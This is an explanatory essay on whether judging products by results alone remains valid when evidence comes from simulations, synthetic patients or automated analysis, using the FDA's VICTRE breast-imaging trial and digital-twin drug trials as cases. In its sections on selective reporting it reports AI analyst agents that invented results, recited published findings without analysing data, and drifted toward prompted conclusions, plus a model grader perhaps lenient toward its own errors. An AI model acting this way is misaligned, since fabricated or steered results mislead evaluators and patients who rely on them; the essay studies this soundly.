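# Can outcome-only evaluation stay valid when the evidence itself is machine-generated?

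## Judging a product by its results, and what that assumes

Outcome-only evaluation means judging a product solely by the results submitted for it, without examining how the product or the results were produced. Process-based assurance is confidence based on inspecting how people made a product or its evidence, through records, audits and required procedures. Regulators, journal editors and evaluators of AI systems use both, in mixtures that vary widely by field. Those mixtures developed when most submitted results came from instruments, patients and human readers. Many results now come from machine-generated evidence, in which a simulation, a generative model or an automated analysis replaces a measurement or a human judgment. It is an open question whether judging by results alone is still valid when the evidence is produced this way.

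A performance standard is a rule that judges a firm by outcomes. It sets the required result and lets the firm choose how to achieve it. In *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (The Regulatory Review, 2017), the law professor Cary Coglianese uses the everyday example of an emissions limit, where the regulator caps pollution and each firm decides how to stay under the cap.

Drug manufacturing is a familiar example of relying on process. The US Food and Drug Administration requires manufacturers to test their tablets but does not consider testing alone adequate. Testing destroys the tablets, so a manufacturer may test only 100 from a batch of 2 million. If one tablet in 10,000 is bad, the batch contains 200 bad tablets, but a random sample of 100 has a 99% chance of including none of them. Even if one in 100 were bad, the sample would miss them all more than a third of the time. The agency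 therefore also requires calibrated equipment, trained staff and reproducible procedures, and relies on these to ensure the quality that sampling cannot confirm.

### Two meanings of "process"

People who argue about "process" often mean either how a firm made its product or how someone produced the evidence about it. For a drug, the first covers who designed it, with what software and how much care. The second covers how many patients took part in the trial, who measured them, which analysis the statistician chose and which results went unreported. An evaluator can ignore how the product was made and still need to know how the evidence was produced. It makes no difference to a patient whether a chemist, an accident or an AI system found the molecule, but it matters a great deal whether the trial data came from real patients.

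The FDA makes this distinction in *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), its draft guidance for drug companies. The draft covers AI that produces information or data to support a decision about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, but not AI used in drug discovery.

The two meanings of "process" are easy to confuse. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) borrows the word "assurance" from business accounting. There, as the paper describes it, an audit checks a firm's statements against its activities, while assurance examines the processes by which the firm produces its records. Assurance in that sense concerns evidence. In the paper's own framework for AI, assessors interview the people who lead, design, build, deploy and use a system, and study its data, models and experimental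 results. Much of that concerns the product. Both are reasonable to ask about, but a demand for "process" that does not specify which one it means could produce a long file on how a team built its system and nothing on how many times the team ran the test.

People who agree that it matters how evidence was made can still disagree about how to check it, and US judges are now debating this. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts evidence rules for the federal courts, has been drafting Rule 707, which would cover AI output offered at trial without an expert witness. One of its concerns is a witness who "pressed the button" on a facial recognition program but has no idea how the program works. Some commenters wanted an expert to explain the system every time, while others thought unbiased validation tests could establish reliability without one. The committee's redraft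 ordinarily requires an expert but allows other proof in exceptional circumstances. In May 2026 the committee returned the rule to further study, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) puts any version more than three years from taking effect.

The commenters who would accept validation tests would also apply outcome-only evaluation to the system that produces the evidence, judging it by its results without asking how it works. That may well be sound, but the validation results would then have to meet the same conditions as the original results.

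### What a machine can supply in place of a measurement

Machine-generated evidence comes in three main kinds. A simulation computes what would happen from a set of equations or assumptions. For example, a model of how the body absorbs and clears a drug predicts its concentration in the blood, which may make some animal studies unnecessary. Synthetic data are records that a model produces to resemble measured ones, as when a company trains a generator on the files of 200 patients and uses it to produce 10,000 more. In an automated analysis, software turns data into a finding without a person checking each step, such as determining from wearable sensor readings whether patients walk better.

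The kinds combine, and an automated analysis of synthetic data from a simulated trial is perfectly possible.

Automated analysis depends on choices that the data don't determine, though it may seem the least suspect of the three because it starts from real data. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), a pilot study, 150 AI coding agents independently tested the same six hypotheses about market quality on ten years of trading records for a single fund. They disagreed with each other much as human teams do. Software that replaces a human analyst therefore still has to make these choices, and fewer people may check them.

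### Four conditions for an informative result

A favourable result is informative only if a bad product would probably not have achieved it. For that to hold, the result must be based on observations of the world, its errors must be independent of the product's errors, the submitter must report every attempt, and a favourable result must be hard to obtain for a bad product. Older kinds of evidence often failed to meet one or another of these conditions too, but machine generation makes all four harder to meet.

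Generated evidence has contact with the world if someone can check it against a reference measurement, meaning a result obtained directly from the world or from expert judgment. A simulation can have this contact indirectly, if people have compared its output with measurements in cases similar enough to the new one. How similar the cases must be depends on the context of use, which is the specific question the model's output will help answer and how much the decision will rely on that output.

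Synthetic data are more likely to mislead here because they look like real data. Statistical precision grows with the square root of the number of records. If an analyst generates 10,000 patients from data on 200 real ones and treats them all as real, the reported average will appear about seven times as precise as the original data can support, because no additional patients were measured.

An automated analysis can report results that don't come from the data at all. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had AI agents test hypotheses on three datasets, including a well-known one on red cards in football. In pilot runs, some agents wrote confident reports with entirely invented results. Others repeated the published findings from memory without analysing the dataset. An evaluator who checked a report written from memory against the literature would have found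 it accurate.

How many flawed products pass a test depends on whether the test's errors are independent of the products' flaws. Suppose one product in ten has a serious flaw, and the test normally misses one flaw in ten. If the misses are unrelated to the flaws, one product in a hundred is flawed and passes. If the test relies on the same mistaken assumption that produced the flaws, it misses all of them, and one product in ten is flawed and passes. This can happen even if the test has a good record on other people's products.

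A product and its test can share a blind spot even when no machine generates the evidence. As Coglianese recounts in The Regulatory Review, US regulators first tested air bags with dummies the size of an average adult man, and firms built air bags that met the standard. The bags put children and smaller adults at additional risk, but the test included no dummies of those sizes. Machine generation makes such overlap easy to create and hard to notice, since one model can design the product, simulate its use and grade the outcome. Bertran and colleagues used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to screen out invalid analyses by four models, one of which was Sonnet itself. It excluded 18% of its own runs and between 26% and 48% of the other models'. Sonnet may have been the best analyst of the four, or it may have been lenient as a grader towards mistakes it would make itself. The exclusion rates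 alone are not enough to tell which.

Outcome-only evaluation also depends on how hard it is for a bad product to pass. Volkswagen evaded US limits on nitrogen oxides for seven years with cars whose software detected an emissions test and reduced the emissions only while the test ran. This is called gaming the test, which means getting a passing result without doing what the test was meant to measure. A computer-checked mathematical proof is very hard to game, because the checker rejects an invalid argument however often its author resubmits it. Most machine-generated evidence falls between these two cases, and how easily it can be gamed depends on how many settings the submitter controls.

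Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, measured how much those settings can affect results. They gave AI agents real survey data and asked whether immigration affects support for the welfare state. Half of the agents received a short paragraph stating a pro-immigration view, half an anti-immigration one, and all had the same instruction to analyse the data rigorously. The effects reported by the two groups differed by 0.020 on average, which is 72% of the gap between human researchers with opposing views on the same question. The researchers then shuffled the data so that immigration had no connection with attitudes to welfare. A gap of 0.008 remained, in the direction of the views the agents had been given.

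### Twenty tries at a worthless product

Selective reporting means running many attempts and submitting only the favourable ones. Its arithmetic is simple. Statisticians commonly call a result significant at the 5% level if a product with no effect would produce one that strong at most 5% of the time. A worthless product therefore has a 95% chance of failing a single test. If it takes twenty independent tests, the chance that it fails every one is 0.95 multiplied by itself twenty times:

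1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 1 − 0.36 = 0.64

The worthless product has about a 64% chance of at least one favourable result in twenty tests. Martin Bland does the same calculation in *Multiple significance tests and the Bonferroni correction* (2004) and adds that twenty tests produce exactly one spurious success on average. The chance of at least one is 23% with five tests, 95% with sixty, and over 99% with a hundred.

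This misleads an evaluator more than the 64% suggests. Suppose an evaluator thinks a product is equally likely to be good or worthless, and uses a test that good products pass 80% of the time and worthless ones 5%. A single honest pass raises the probability that the product is good from 50% to 94%. If the submitter instead runs the test twenty times and sends in a pass if there is one, a good product will almost certainly produce one and a worthless product will do so 64% of the time. The pass then raises the probability only to 61%, but the evaluator sees the same document in both cases.

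The Bonferroni correction, a standard fix, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With twenty tests, a result has to reach 0.05/20, or 0.0025, and the chance that a worthless product gets through falls back to about 5%. But the evaluator needs to know that there were twenty tests, which is a fact about how the evidence was produced and can't be learned from the winning result alone.

Real attempts are seldom independent, so the 64% is a benchmark rather than a forecast. Bland describes a 1980 experiment in which Lee and colleagues randomly divided the records of 1,073 past heart patients into two groups and pretended that each group had received a different treatment. As expected, overall survival did not differ between the groups. But when the researchers split the patients by two measures of severity, one subgroup, the sickest patients, showed a significant difference. A doctor could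 easily have explained this by saying that the supposedly better treatment helps most where the disease is worst.

Related attempts can also add up to much less than the formula implies. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) discusses MLE-bench, which tests AI agents on 75 past machine-learning competitions. One agent reached medal standard in 16.9% of single attempts. If every attempt at every competition had carried the same independent chance, eight tries would have produced at least one medal 77% of the time. They did so only 34.1% of the time, so the successes must have clustered on the same competitions. Still, eight tries doubled the score. The paper points out that best-of-eight answers a different operational question from single-attempt success, though it does not object to the measure itself. A buyer who will run the agent once needs the lower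 number.

Easy repetition does no harm, and even helps, when the submitter reports every run. If a worthless product succeeds once in twenty tests, the full record makes it look worthless, and a hundred tests would make that clearer. But when the evaluator sees only the best run, extra runs raise the reported result without improving the product. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of twenty independent runs will average almost 1.9 standard deviations above the true level, and the best of a hundred about 2.5.

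Cost used to limit this. A firm that has to recruit patients for each attempt will rarely make twenty. The agents in the immigration study took about 15 minutes and $1.68 to run roughly a hundred candidate analyses, so twenty analyses cost around 34 cents. Cheaper evidence may also change which products firms put forward. The search affected the results in that study. Miao and colleagues had each agent fit ten models in each of ten rounds and then choose one of the hundred to report. Agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results in the first round, but the gap widened over later rounds and widened again when they chose what to report.

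Bertran and colleagues found much less effect from belief alone. Telling an agent that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible shifted its conclusions only modestly. An instruction to look for support had a much larger effect. The share of analyses supporting the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher, depending on the dataset, under the framing that openly encouraged searching for favourable results than under the most sceptical one. Belief may affect conclusions mainly through long searches that end in a choice, which Miao's team required and Bertran's did not, but neither experiment settles this.

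Machines can also help evaluators work around the missing attempts. Miao and colleagues propose having AI agents produce thousands of defensible analyses of the same data and comparing the submitted analysis with them. Their "m-value" is the probability that an analysis drawn from this collection would be at least as extreme as the reported one. For the immigration question, the collection held 4,392 analyses and cost about $100. Of the statistically significant results that human teams had reported, 40% fell in the most extreme 5% of the collection. The m-value depends on which agents and prompts the evaluator uses, although a second system agreed on 93% of the flagged cases. The method also requires the evaluator to have the data, and it works only for studies that can be repeated by rerunning the analysis, unlike chemistry experiments, which require laboratory work that would cost more.

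### The case for each kind of assurance

Judging by results lets firms use any method that works. A firm can cut emissions with the conventional filter or an unusual alternative, and it can look for the cheapest option. A rule that prescribes the filter limits firms to the technology its drafters knew. *Performance Standards vs. Design Standards*, by Montgomery, McLaughlin and colleagues, describes performance standards as generally accepted best practice in rulemaking, but notes that agencies often prescribe designs anyway. A requirement for results is also harder to satisfy with paperwork. A company can keep immaculate records, train all its staff and still sell a product that does not work, and an inspector who reads only the records will pass it.

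These are good arguments, but the evidence for them is weaker than their popularity suggests. Coglianese, in The Regulatory Review, calls the superiority of performance standards "largely theoretical, even conjectural", and warns that the flexibility that lets firms innovate also lets them evade the standards. An accurate result also doesn't guarantee a good product. US regulators once required medicine containers that children could not open. Firms complied, but adults could not open the containers either, and some left the caps off, which exposed children to the pills.

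The argument for process-based assurance begins with failures too rare to show up in a test. The tablet sample is one example. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written for the US Defense Department, gives another. A passenger jet is unlikely to land on a highway, but people expect a self-driving car to avoid hitting one that does. No test programme will cover every such event. Food regulators reached a similar view about contamination. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describe a food-safety system that continuously monitors critical points along the production line instead of relying on tests of the finished food.

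Hidden choices in an analysis can also bias generated evidence. In the immigration study, analyses that measured immigration by the stock of migrants in a country leaned strongly towards a negative effect on welfare support, while those that used the flow of new arrivals leaned towards a positive one. Either measure is defensible. Miao and colleagues gave reviewers a summary of each agent's chosen analysis, about as detailed as a published paper, and asked whether it contained a major error. An AI reviewer passed 86% of 160 analyses. Human experts, by majority vote, passed 78% of a sample of 40, but they agreed with each other only weakly, so passing is a rather loose standard. The reviewers were looking for errors, and most of these reports may have contained none. The bias came from the agent's choice of which defensible analysis to submit.

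To see that, someone has to read the trace log, the step-by-step record of what an automated system ran, measured and discarded. Bertran and colleagues gave their AI grader the full transcripts because only these showed whether the reported numbers matched what the code had computed. The grader rejected over half of the runs in which agents had been told to seek confirmation and fewer than a quarter of the rest. But the accepted runs still tended to favor the conclusions their instructions favored, so checking the full transcripts for errors did not remove the instructions' influence.

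Process-based assurance also depends on an unproved premise, that good procedures lead to good products. Kim and colleagues say their framework does not try to establish this. They take it as widely accepted and think a rigorous test would need long-term studies in many fields.

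## A simulated breast-imaging trial that agreed with a human one

The case for replacing measurement with simulation is strongest where people understand the physics well, as they do with X-rays. In 2018, FDA scientists reran a finished clinical trial of a breast scanner on a computer, without patients or radiologists, to see whether the simulated trial would have led a regulator to the same decision. They called the simulated trial VICTRE, for Virtual Imaging Clinical Trial for Regulatory Evaluation.

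The decision was whether digital breast tomosynthesis could replace digital mammography. Mammography produces a flat X-ray image, in which overlapping tissue can hide a tumour. Tomosynthesis takes X-rays from a range of angles, and software combines them into a stack of thin slices.

In *Evaluation of Digital Breast Tomosynthesis as Replacement of Full-Field Digital Mammography*, Badano, Graff and colleagues (2018) compared their simulation with a human trial that ran from 2012 to 2016 and supported an application to the FDA for a Siemens scanner. They report that the trial had 400 women at seven sites, but they describe in detail a cohort of 326, of whom 104 had cancer confirmed by biopsy. Each woman had both types of scan, and was therefore exposed to radiation twice, and 31 radiologists read the images.

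### From random anatomy to a reader's score

The simulated trial began with a program that filled a breast-shaped volume with randomly generated fat, glandular tissue, ducts, blood vessels and ligaments, in detail down to 50 micrometres. The researchers made 3,000 of these virtual patients in four breast sizes, each with its own typical density, and dropped 14 because of computing errors. Engineering software then compressed each virtual breast to a thickness of 3.5 to 6 cm, as the plates of a real scanner would.

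Next the researchers inserted lesions into 1,944 of the 2,986 compressed breasts, up to eight in each to save computing time. Each lesion was either a mass with spiky edges, 5 mm across and 2% denser than glandular tissue, or a cluster of five specks of calcium, each less than 0.2 mm wide. The program placed the lesions at random among the sites where breast cancers commonly start.

The X-ray images came from a Monte Carlo simulation, which used known probabilities to generate a very large number of random X-ray paths from the source, through the breast, to the detector. The researchers modelled the source and detector on the scanner's technical specifications and did not tune any parameter to make the two trials' performance results agree. For tomosynthesis, they simulated 25 views across a 50-degree arc. Siemens keeps its reconstruction software secret, so they combined the views with a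 different algorithm.

Thirty mathematical readers then took the place of the radiologists. Each reader reduces a patch of image to a few numbers and learns from examples how to weight them into a single score for the presence of a lesion. For each class of breast density, each reader trained on a different set of 100 pairs of patches, with and without a lesion. Their task was easier than a radiologist's because they were given the lesion's shape and exact location and only had to determine whether it was present.

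### Where the two trials agreed

Both trials measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a reader scores a randomly chosen case with cancer higher than a randomly chosen case without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect reading gives 1. The figures in brackets are standard errors, and two standard errors either side of a result is roughly its 95% confidence interval.

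| Lesions | Trial | Mammography | Tomosynthesis | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Human | 0.818 (0.019) | 0.861 (0.019) | +0.043 (0.017) |
| All | Simulated | 0.901 (0.006) | 0.960 (0.004) | +0.059 (0.006) |
| Masses | Human | 0.858 (0.018) | 0.923 (0.018) | +0.065 (0.017) |
| Masses | Simulated | 0.830 (0.007) | 0.921 (0.005) | +0.090 (0.008) |
| Calcifications | Human | 0.796 (0.042) | 0.749 (0.041) | −0.047 (0.032) |
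| Calcifications | Simulated | 0.971 (0.004) | 0.998 (<0.001) | +0.027 (0.004) |

Tomosynthesis performed better overall in both trials, and the two estimates of its advantage differ by less than one standard error. The results for masses also match reasonably well.

For calcifications, the two trials gave opposite results, +0.027 in the simulation and −0.047 in the human trial. Badano and colleagues call these results consistent because tomosynthesis helped more with masses than with calcifications in both trials, but that is a generous reading. The gap is about 2.3 times its standard error, which chance alone would produce roughly one time in fifty. It could still be a fluke, since it is one of three comparisons and the human figure rests on only 29 calcified lesions. But someone who had seen only the simulation would have concluded with great confidence that tomosynthesis finds calcifications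 better, which the human trial does not support.

The simulated trial's mix of lesions also brought its overall result closer to the human one. Half of the simulated lesions were calcifications, while the human trial had 85 masses and 29 calcified lesions. Reweighting the simulated results to the human ratio raises the simulated advantage from 0.059 to about 0.074, which is still within two standard errors of the human result but further from it.

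### What gives the agreement weight

A single match with a human trial would mean little if nobody could see how the simulation produced it. VICTRE uses standard physics, and researchers can check many of its parts separately. Simulated radiation doses were within 15% of those in the human trial. Image texture changed between mammography and tomosynthesis as other researchers had observed in patients.

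The manufacturer also had no part in the simulation. The FDA team worked from specifications and general physics, so the scanner and its test were less likely to share an unnoticed flaw.

In early runs, the researchers did tune the lesions until mammography performed about as well as earlier reports had led them to expect. To prevent bias, they did not analyse tomosynthesis at that stage, and they fixed all the models before the pilot study. They therefore partly chose mammography's performance level, but they did not set the difference between the two methods, which could have favoured either one. An evaluator could not learn this from the AUCs, which might have looked much the same if the researchers had tuned the performance of both methods.

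VICTRE thus separates the two meanings of "process" rather cleanly. The researchers needed to know what the scanner does, but not how Siemens developed it. They disclosed almost everything about the evidence, including the code, parameters and data.

### What the match leaves open

The researchers finalized their models after the human trial had ended, and they used that trial to design their simulated one. Even with the precautions they took, the agreement between the two trials is weaker evidence than a correct prediction made before the human results were known.

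The small standard errors can also mislead, because they reflect the number of virtual patients and readers, not anything the model leaves out. Badano, who led the study, remarks in the 2021 paper *In silico imaging clinical trials* that 30,000 virtual patients would have reduced the uncertainty without essentially changing the findings. The larger sample would not have fixed the calcification result either, if its cause was something missing from the simulation.

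Badano and colleagues suggest patient movement as one possible explanation. A tomosynthesis scan takes many times longer than a mammogram, so a patient who moves may blur it more, and blur matters most for tiny specks. VICTRE's simulated patients kept perfectly still. The paper also notes that the human trial counted any lesion with a calcified finding as a calcification. The study tested neither explanation.

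The simulation also left out tissue distortions and asymmetries, which made up 15% of the lesions in the human trial. It used one view of each breast, while the radiologists had two. And radiologists must search the whole image and judge whether what they find is malignant. Badano says nobody knows how searching affects the comparison between the two methods.

Comparing two devices is easier than measuring one, because many wrong assumptions affect both devices alike and cancel out. VICTRE's results partly support this. Across all lesions, the simulated AUCs were higher than the human ones by 0.083 for mammography and 0.099 for tomosynthesis, but the difference between the devices was off by only 0.016. For calcifications, the simulated AUCs were too high by 0.175 and 0.249, which put the difference off by 0.074. Errors would not cancel this way in a claim about how many cancers a single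 new device finds, and Badano would require much stronger validation for such a claim.

VICTRE took 1.75 years, compared with about four for the human trial, and the researchers estimate that it used a third of the resources. Badano says that once the software is in place, a large parallel computer can run a complete trial with thousands of patients in a day. That speed allows a regulator to examine rare kinds of patient that no human trial could recruit. But it would also allow a manufacturer to try one set of assumptions after another, and Badano warns that people could tweak models to favour a particular technology.

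### Testing the parts as well as the total

Regulators and engineers now have more formal ways to decide how far to trust a simulated trial. *Credibility assessment of in silico clinical trials for medical devices* (Pathmanathan, Aycock and colleagues, 2024) divides this assessment into three tasks. Verification checks that the software solves its equations correctly, validation compares its output with real-world data, and uncertainty quantification estimates how far errors in the inputs could shift the result.

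A 2018 standard from the engineering society ASME lists 23 factors to examine and requires more rigour when more depends on the model. But it assumes a single comparison, and its language suits laboratory bench tests better than patient populations. FDA guidance built on the standard accepts eight categories of evidence. Pathmanathan's team use it to propose that developers test the device model against bench measurements, then the patient model against clinical data, then the two together, and finally the whole virtual cohort against a real population.

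VICTRE's match with the human trial belongs to the final stage. Pathmanathan and colleagues warn that a match at this stage can be the "right answer for the wrong reason", and want it to support tests of the parts, not replace them. For example, an evaluator who looked only at VICTRE's overall difference would have missed the disagreement on calcifications, which made up half of the simulated lesions.

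The mathematical reader is probably the weakest part. Earlier experiments had found that the performance of this type of reader tracks human performance on roughly round targets against fairly plain backgrounds. That provides some support, but searching a breast image as a radiologist does is a very different task. Pathmanathan and colleagues know of no example of anyone validating a model of a clinician against independent data.

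Their review includes another encouraging case. A simulated trial with more than 11,000 simple heart models reproduced the result of a real trial of two implanted defibrillators, a result that had contradicted the real trial's hypothesis. Here too, the real result was available before the simulation. Another proposal avoids this problem by running the simulated and human trials in parallel. It gives the virtual patients more weight the better they agree with the real ones, up to a fixed limit, so the human results always dominate.

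### Mammograms without a breast

VICTRE computed its images from anatomy and physics. A generative AI model instead learns to produce mammograms from examples, much as other models learn to generate simulated patients for drug trials. It has no separate model of the breast or the X-ray beam that anyone could test, so researchers compare its images with those of real patients.

The Fréchet Inception Distance, a common score, measures how much the statistical features of two sets of images differ, so lower is better. In *Knowledge-based anomaly detection for identifying network-induced shape artifacts* (2025), two sets of synthetic mammograms scored 22 and 43, within the range of 10 to 50 reported for similar images. Some of the images still contained artifacts, and large breasts were more common than in the patient data.

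In *Beyond Fidelity*, FDA researchers Kahaki, Webber and colleagues (2026) later compared images from the same two sets with 3,775 patient images from Emory University in the United States. They measured how much the range of features in each set overlapped with the range in the patient images. The overlap was 76% for images from a model trained on Swedish mammograms and 41% for images from one trained on Vietnamese mammograms. The researchers state that such scores do not establish that the images suit any particular clinical use, and they are still studying how the scores relate to performance on real tasks.

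The statistician Yulia Gel and colleagues address that harder question with a method published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026. Gel wants trials with synthetic data to reach the same conclusions as trials with real people. The method combines statistics with computational topology, which describes shapes by features such as their holes and connected pieces. The team tested it by comparing synthetic mammograms with patient data across different radiation doses, according to the university's announcement, published by Healthcare in Europe as *Building trust in AI-generated health data* (2026). The announcement includes no figures or conclusion about whether the synthetic images could have replaced the real ones.

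VICTRE could compare conclusions directly because a human trial already existed. A new device would have no such trial, so a regulator would have to infer from the resemblance of the images that the conclusions would also agree, and these scores do not yet justify that inference.

### Approval on simulated patients alone

The FDA used the human trial to decide on the Siemens scanner. It is unclear whether any regulator has since approved a device based on simulated patients alone. Pathmanathan and colleagues describe eight simulated device studies but present none as the sole basis for an approval.

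Researchers already rely heavily on simulation to answer some narrower questions. Metal implants can heat up inside an MRI scanner, and it would be unethical to expose patients deliberately to find out how much. Engineers instead estimate the heating with virtual bodies, including a set of 15 built from data on 12 people, and check the model of the implant against measurements in a gel.

The FDA's *Addressing the Limitations of Medical Data in AI* lists VICTRE's software in the agency's catalogue of regulatory science tools, which makes it easier to find but is not an approval. In November 2026 Healthcare in Europe still described the agency as "exploring" synthetic alternatives to human data. Badano and colleagues intended simulated trials to complement human ones and make them smaller. A human trial with more than 100,000 patients was under way in 2024 on the original question of how tomosynthesis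 compares with mammography.

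## Generated patients in drug trials

The FDA team computed its X-ray images from physics, but nobody can compute that way how a patient with leukaemia or Alzheimer's disease will fare over two years. To simulate such patients, developers train a model on the records of earlier ones. The model uses a new patient's age, test results and history to predict how the disease will progress. Drug companies often call the simulated patient a digital twin, an engineering term for a virtual copy of a particular machine, kept up to date with sensor readings.

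A patient model can play a small part in a trial or replace it entirely. In *Digital Twins for Clinical Development*, Yang (2026), a statistician at the drug company AbbVie, sorts the possible uses into five levels. A trial records each patient's baseline characteristics, treatment and response, and the levels differ in which of these the model generates.

| Level | What is measured | What the model generates |
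|---|---|---|
| 1. Prognostic adjustment | Characteristics, treatment and responses | One predicted outcome per patient |
| 2. Response forecasting | Characteristics, treatment and early responses | The responses still to come |
| 3. Virtual controls | Characteristics, and responses to the treatment | Responses without the treatment |
| 4. Synthetic population | Published averages for a target population | Individual baseline profiles that fit the averages |
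| 5. Fully synthetic trial | Nothing from the future trial | Patients and their responses |

Levels 2, 4 and 5 mostly help companies plan. A company might forecast the rest of a running trial to decide whether to prepare the next one, or simulate a future trial many times to choose its size. At level 4, it might compare its drug with a rival's when the rival has published only averages. It generates patient profiles that fit those averages, finds its own patients who resemble them, and compares those patients' outcomes with the published ones.

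Yang proposes that the evidence needed to support a model should depend on its context of use and how serious a mistake would be, rather than on how much data it generates. A wholly generated trial that helps a company choose a sample size can therefore need less scrutiny than a virtual control arm that replaces placebo patients in an application for approval.

### Predicting the outcome of each real patient

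Prognostic adjustment is the most established use. A model learns from untreated patients in earlier trials and predicts how each new participant would fare without the drug, using only information from before treatment begins. The statistician fixes the model, calculates a score for every participant and then fits an equation to the trial's results. Leaving out any other baseline measurements, it is:

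outcome = β₀ + τ × treatment + β₁ × score + error

τ is the estimated effect of the drug. The score accounts for some of the variation between patients that would otherwise obscure that effect. If scores and outcomes have a correlation of ρ within each arm, adjusting for the score reduces the variance of the estimate to about 1 − ρ² times its original value. A correlation of 0.5 removes a quarter of the variance, the same reduction as recruiting a third more patients.

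A bad model does little damage here because, according to Yang, a poor score reduces efficiency but not validity. If the model predicts every outcome 0.1 too high, the error is the same in both arms and cancels. If the scores are pure noise, the fitted β₁ will be close to zero and the adjustment will do almost nothing. A model may also badly misjudge one kind of patient, but randomisation gives those patients an equal chance of being assigned to either arm.

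An evaluator therefore doesn't need to know how the developer built the model. But the developer has to fix the score and the analysis before seeing the results, because trying twenty scores and reporting the most flattering one would be selective reporting.

The gains so far are modest. *Integrating RCTs, RWD, and AI/ML* (Yang, Gamalo and Fu, 2025) describes a test on AWARE, a completed trial of 453 people with early Alzheimer's disease. Researchers trained a model on data from 6,736 people in earlier studies and added its predictions to the AWARE analysis. This reduced the unexplained variance in outcomes at week 96 by 9 to 15%, so a trial smaller by the same percentage could have had the same power. In 2022, the European Medicines Agency accepted this kind of adjustment for phase 2 and 3 trials that measure outcomes on a continuous scale.

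### Counting generated patients as real ones

The same small error has very different consequences when a developer adds generated patients to the trial and analyses them as if they were real. Suppose a trial has 100 real patients per arm and the developer adds 900 generated ones to each. Outcomes have a standard deviation of 1, and the drug does nothing. The generator has a flaw, however: its treated patients do 0.1 better on average than its untreated ones. The pooled estimate then centres on

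(100 × 0 + 900 × 0.1) / 1,000 = 0.09

and the usual formula, which assumes 1,000 real patients per arm, gives a standard error of

√(1/1,000 + 1/1,000) ≈ 0.045.

The estimate centres about two standard errors from zero, almost exactly on the threshold for significance at the 5% level, so the result will be significant about half the time. The 100 real patients per arm alone would have given a standard error of 0.141 and a false positive only 5% of the time. With 9,900 generated patients per arm, the estimate centres on 0.099, the standard error shrinks to 0.014, and nearly every such trial will show a significant effect for a worthless drug.

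A flaw of 0.1 can easily arise. Suppose the developer trains the generator on the trial's own 200 patients and it reproduces their averages perfectly. Even if the drug has no effect, the two groups of 100 patients will differ by chance, and by more than 0.095 half the time. The generator reproduces that difference in all of its patients as if the drug had caused it. The false positive rate, averaged over these chance differences, is about 55%.

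Statisticians have a correction for the simplest version of this problem, an analysis of generated records alone. In *Debiasing Synthetic Data Generated by Deep Generative Models* (2024), the correction is to multiply the standard error by √(1 + m/n), where m is the number of generated records and n the number of original ones. For 900 patients generated from 100, the factor is √10, or about 3.2. It raises the standard error from 0.047 to 0.149, slightly above the 0.141 from the real patients, so the 900 generated patients contain slightly less information than the 100 the model learned from.

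Even this correction can be too small. In *The Real Deal Behind the Artificial Appeal*, Decruyenaere, Dehaene and colleagues (2023) ran simulations in which data from deep generative models, the large neural networks that most developers now use, still produced too many false positives after the correction. Estimates from these models converge more slowly than the correction assumes as the original data grow, so the corrected standard error remains too low.

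The same false precision appears with data from real trials. *Evaluating virtual-control-augmented trials for reproducing treatment effects from original RCTs* (Fernandes, Porcher and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzes a stroke trial called IST as if recruitment to its control arm had stopped early, replacing the missing controls with patients generated from those already recruited. In the full trial, the estimated effect of treatment on the risk of death or dependency at 14 days was −1.2 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.4. The estimate was −2.1 points when half of the controls were generated and +0.4 when 90% were.

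None of these estimates differs clearly from zero, and estimates should become less stable when a trial loses most of its controls. But the reported standard error stayed at 1.4 throughout. If the arms were equal in size, using only the real patients who remained in the 90% version would give a standard error of about 3.3, and readers could not see that difference in the results.

### Resemblance to real patients

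As with the synthetic mammograms, a close resemblance to real patients is weak evidence that the estimated treatment effect is right. *Toward Valid Generative Clinical Trial Data with Survival Endpoints* (2025) tested several generators on trials that measure the time until an event such as death. All of them, including some with good similarity scores, produced too many false positives. Keeping only the most suitable generated datasets helped, but false positives still rose as more generated patients were added to real ones.

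*Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) found much the same in two trials of ways to encourage vaccination. The researchers trained language models on related studies and on a small pilot of each trial. In most arms, the share of synthetic participants who got vaccinated was within sampling error of the human share. But the trials were designed to measure differences between arms, and the models' estimates of those differences followed the pilot's, including its noise. Across eight such comparisons, the researchers could not distinguish the models' errors from those of forecasts that used no model.

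### The corrections that statisticians accept

When developers add synthetic data to train a diagnostic model, they can test on held-out real patients whether the model improved. A trial has no such check, because nobody knows the drug's true effect. Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?*, say this leaves results from pooled data in an "epistemic limbo", where they may be more or less accurate than results from the real patients alone. They discuss a proposal to generate the missing patients when a cancer trial recruits too few. Its developers tested the method by replicating known results, but a trial that is actually short of patients has no full result to compare against.

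Kulynych and colleagues accept methods that account for the model's errors, including prognostic adjustment, multiple imputation and prediction-powered inference. In multiple imputation, an older method, the analyst fills in missing values several times with different plausible draws and widens the confidence interval according to how much the answers vary. Prediction-powered inference uses a small measured sample to correct the generated values. In one application, it increased the statistical power of trials with partly predicted outcomes while keeping the estimates valid.

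These methods cover a limited range of cases. Prediction-powered inference works for averages, quantiles and some regressions, but not yet for many complex causal analyses. Most of the methods also assume real patients with some values missing, and research on wholly generated patients has only recently begun. Even a valid method may leave the estimate no more precise than before.

The worked example shows why wholly generated patients are the harder case. To correct the generator's flaw of 0.1, an analyst would have to measure it against the 100 real patients per arm. That measurement has a standard error of about 0.15, so the corrected estimate would be roughly as uncertain as one from the real patients alone. A model adds precision when it predicts the outcomes of particular real patients, because the analyst can subtract the predictable part of each outcome. The analyst can't do this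 for a generated patient, who has no real outcome.

### Predicting trial results without knowing the drug

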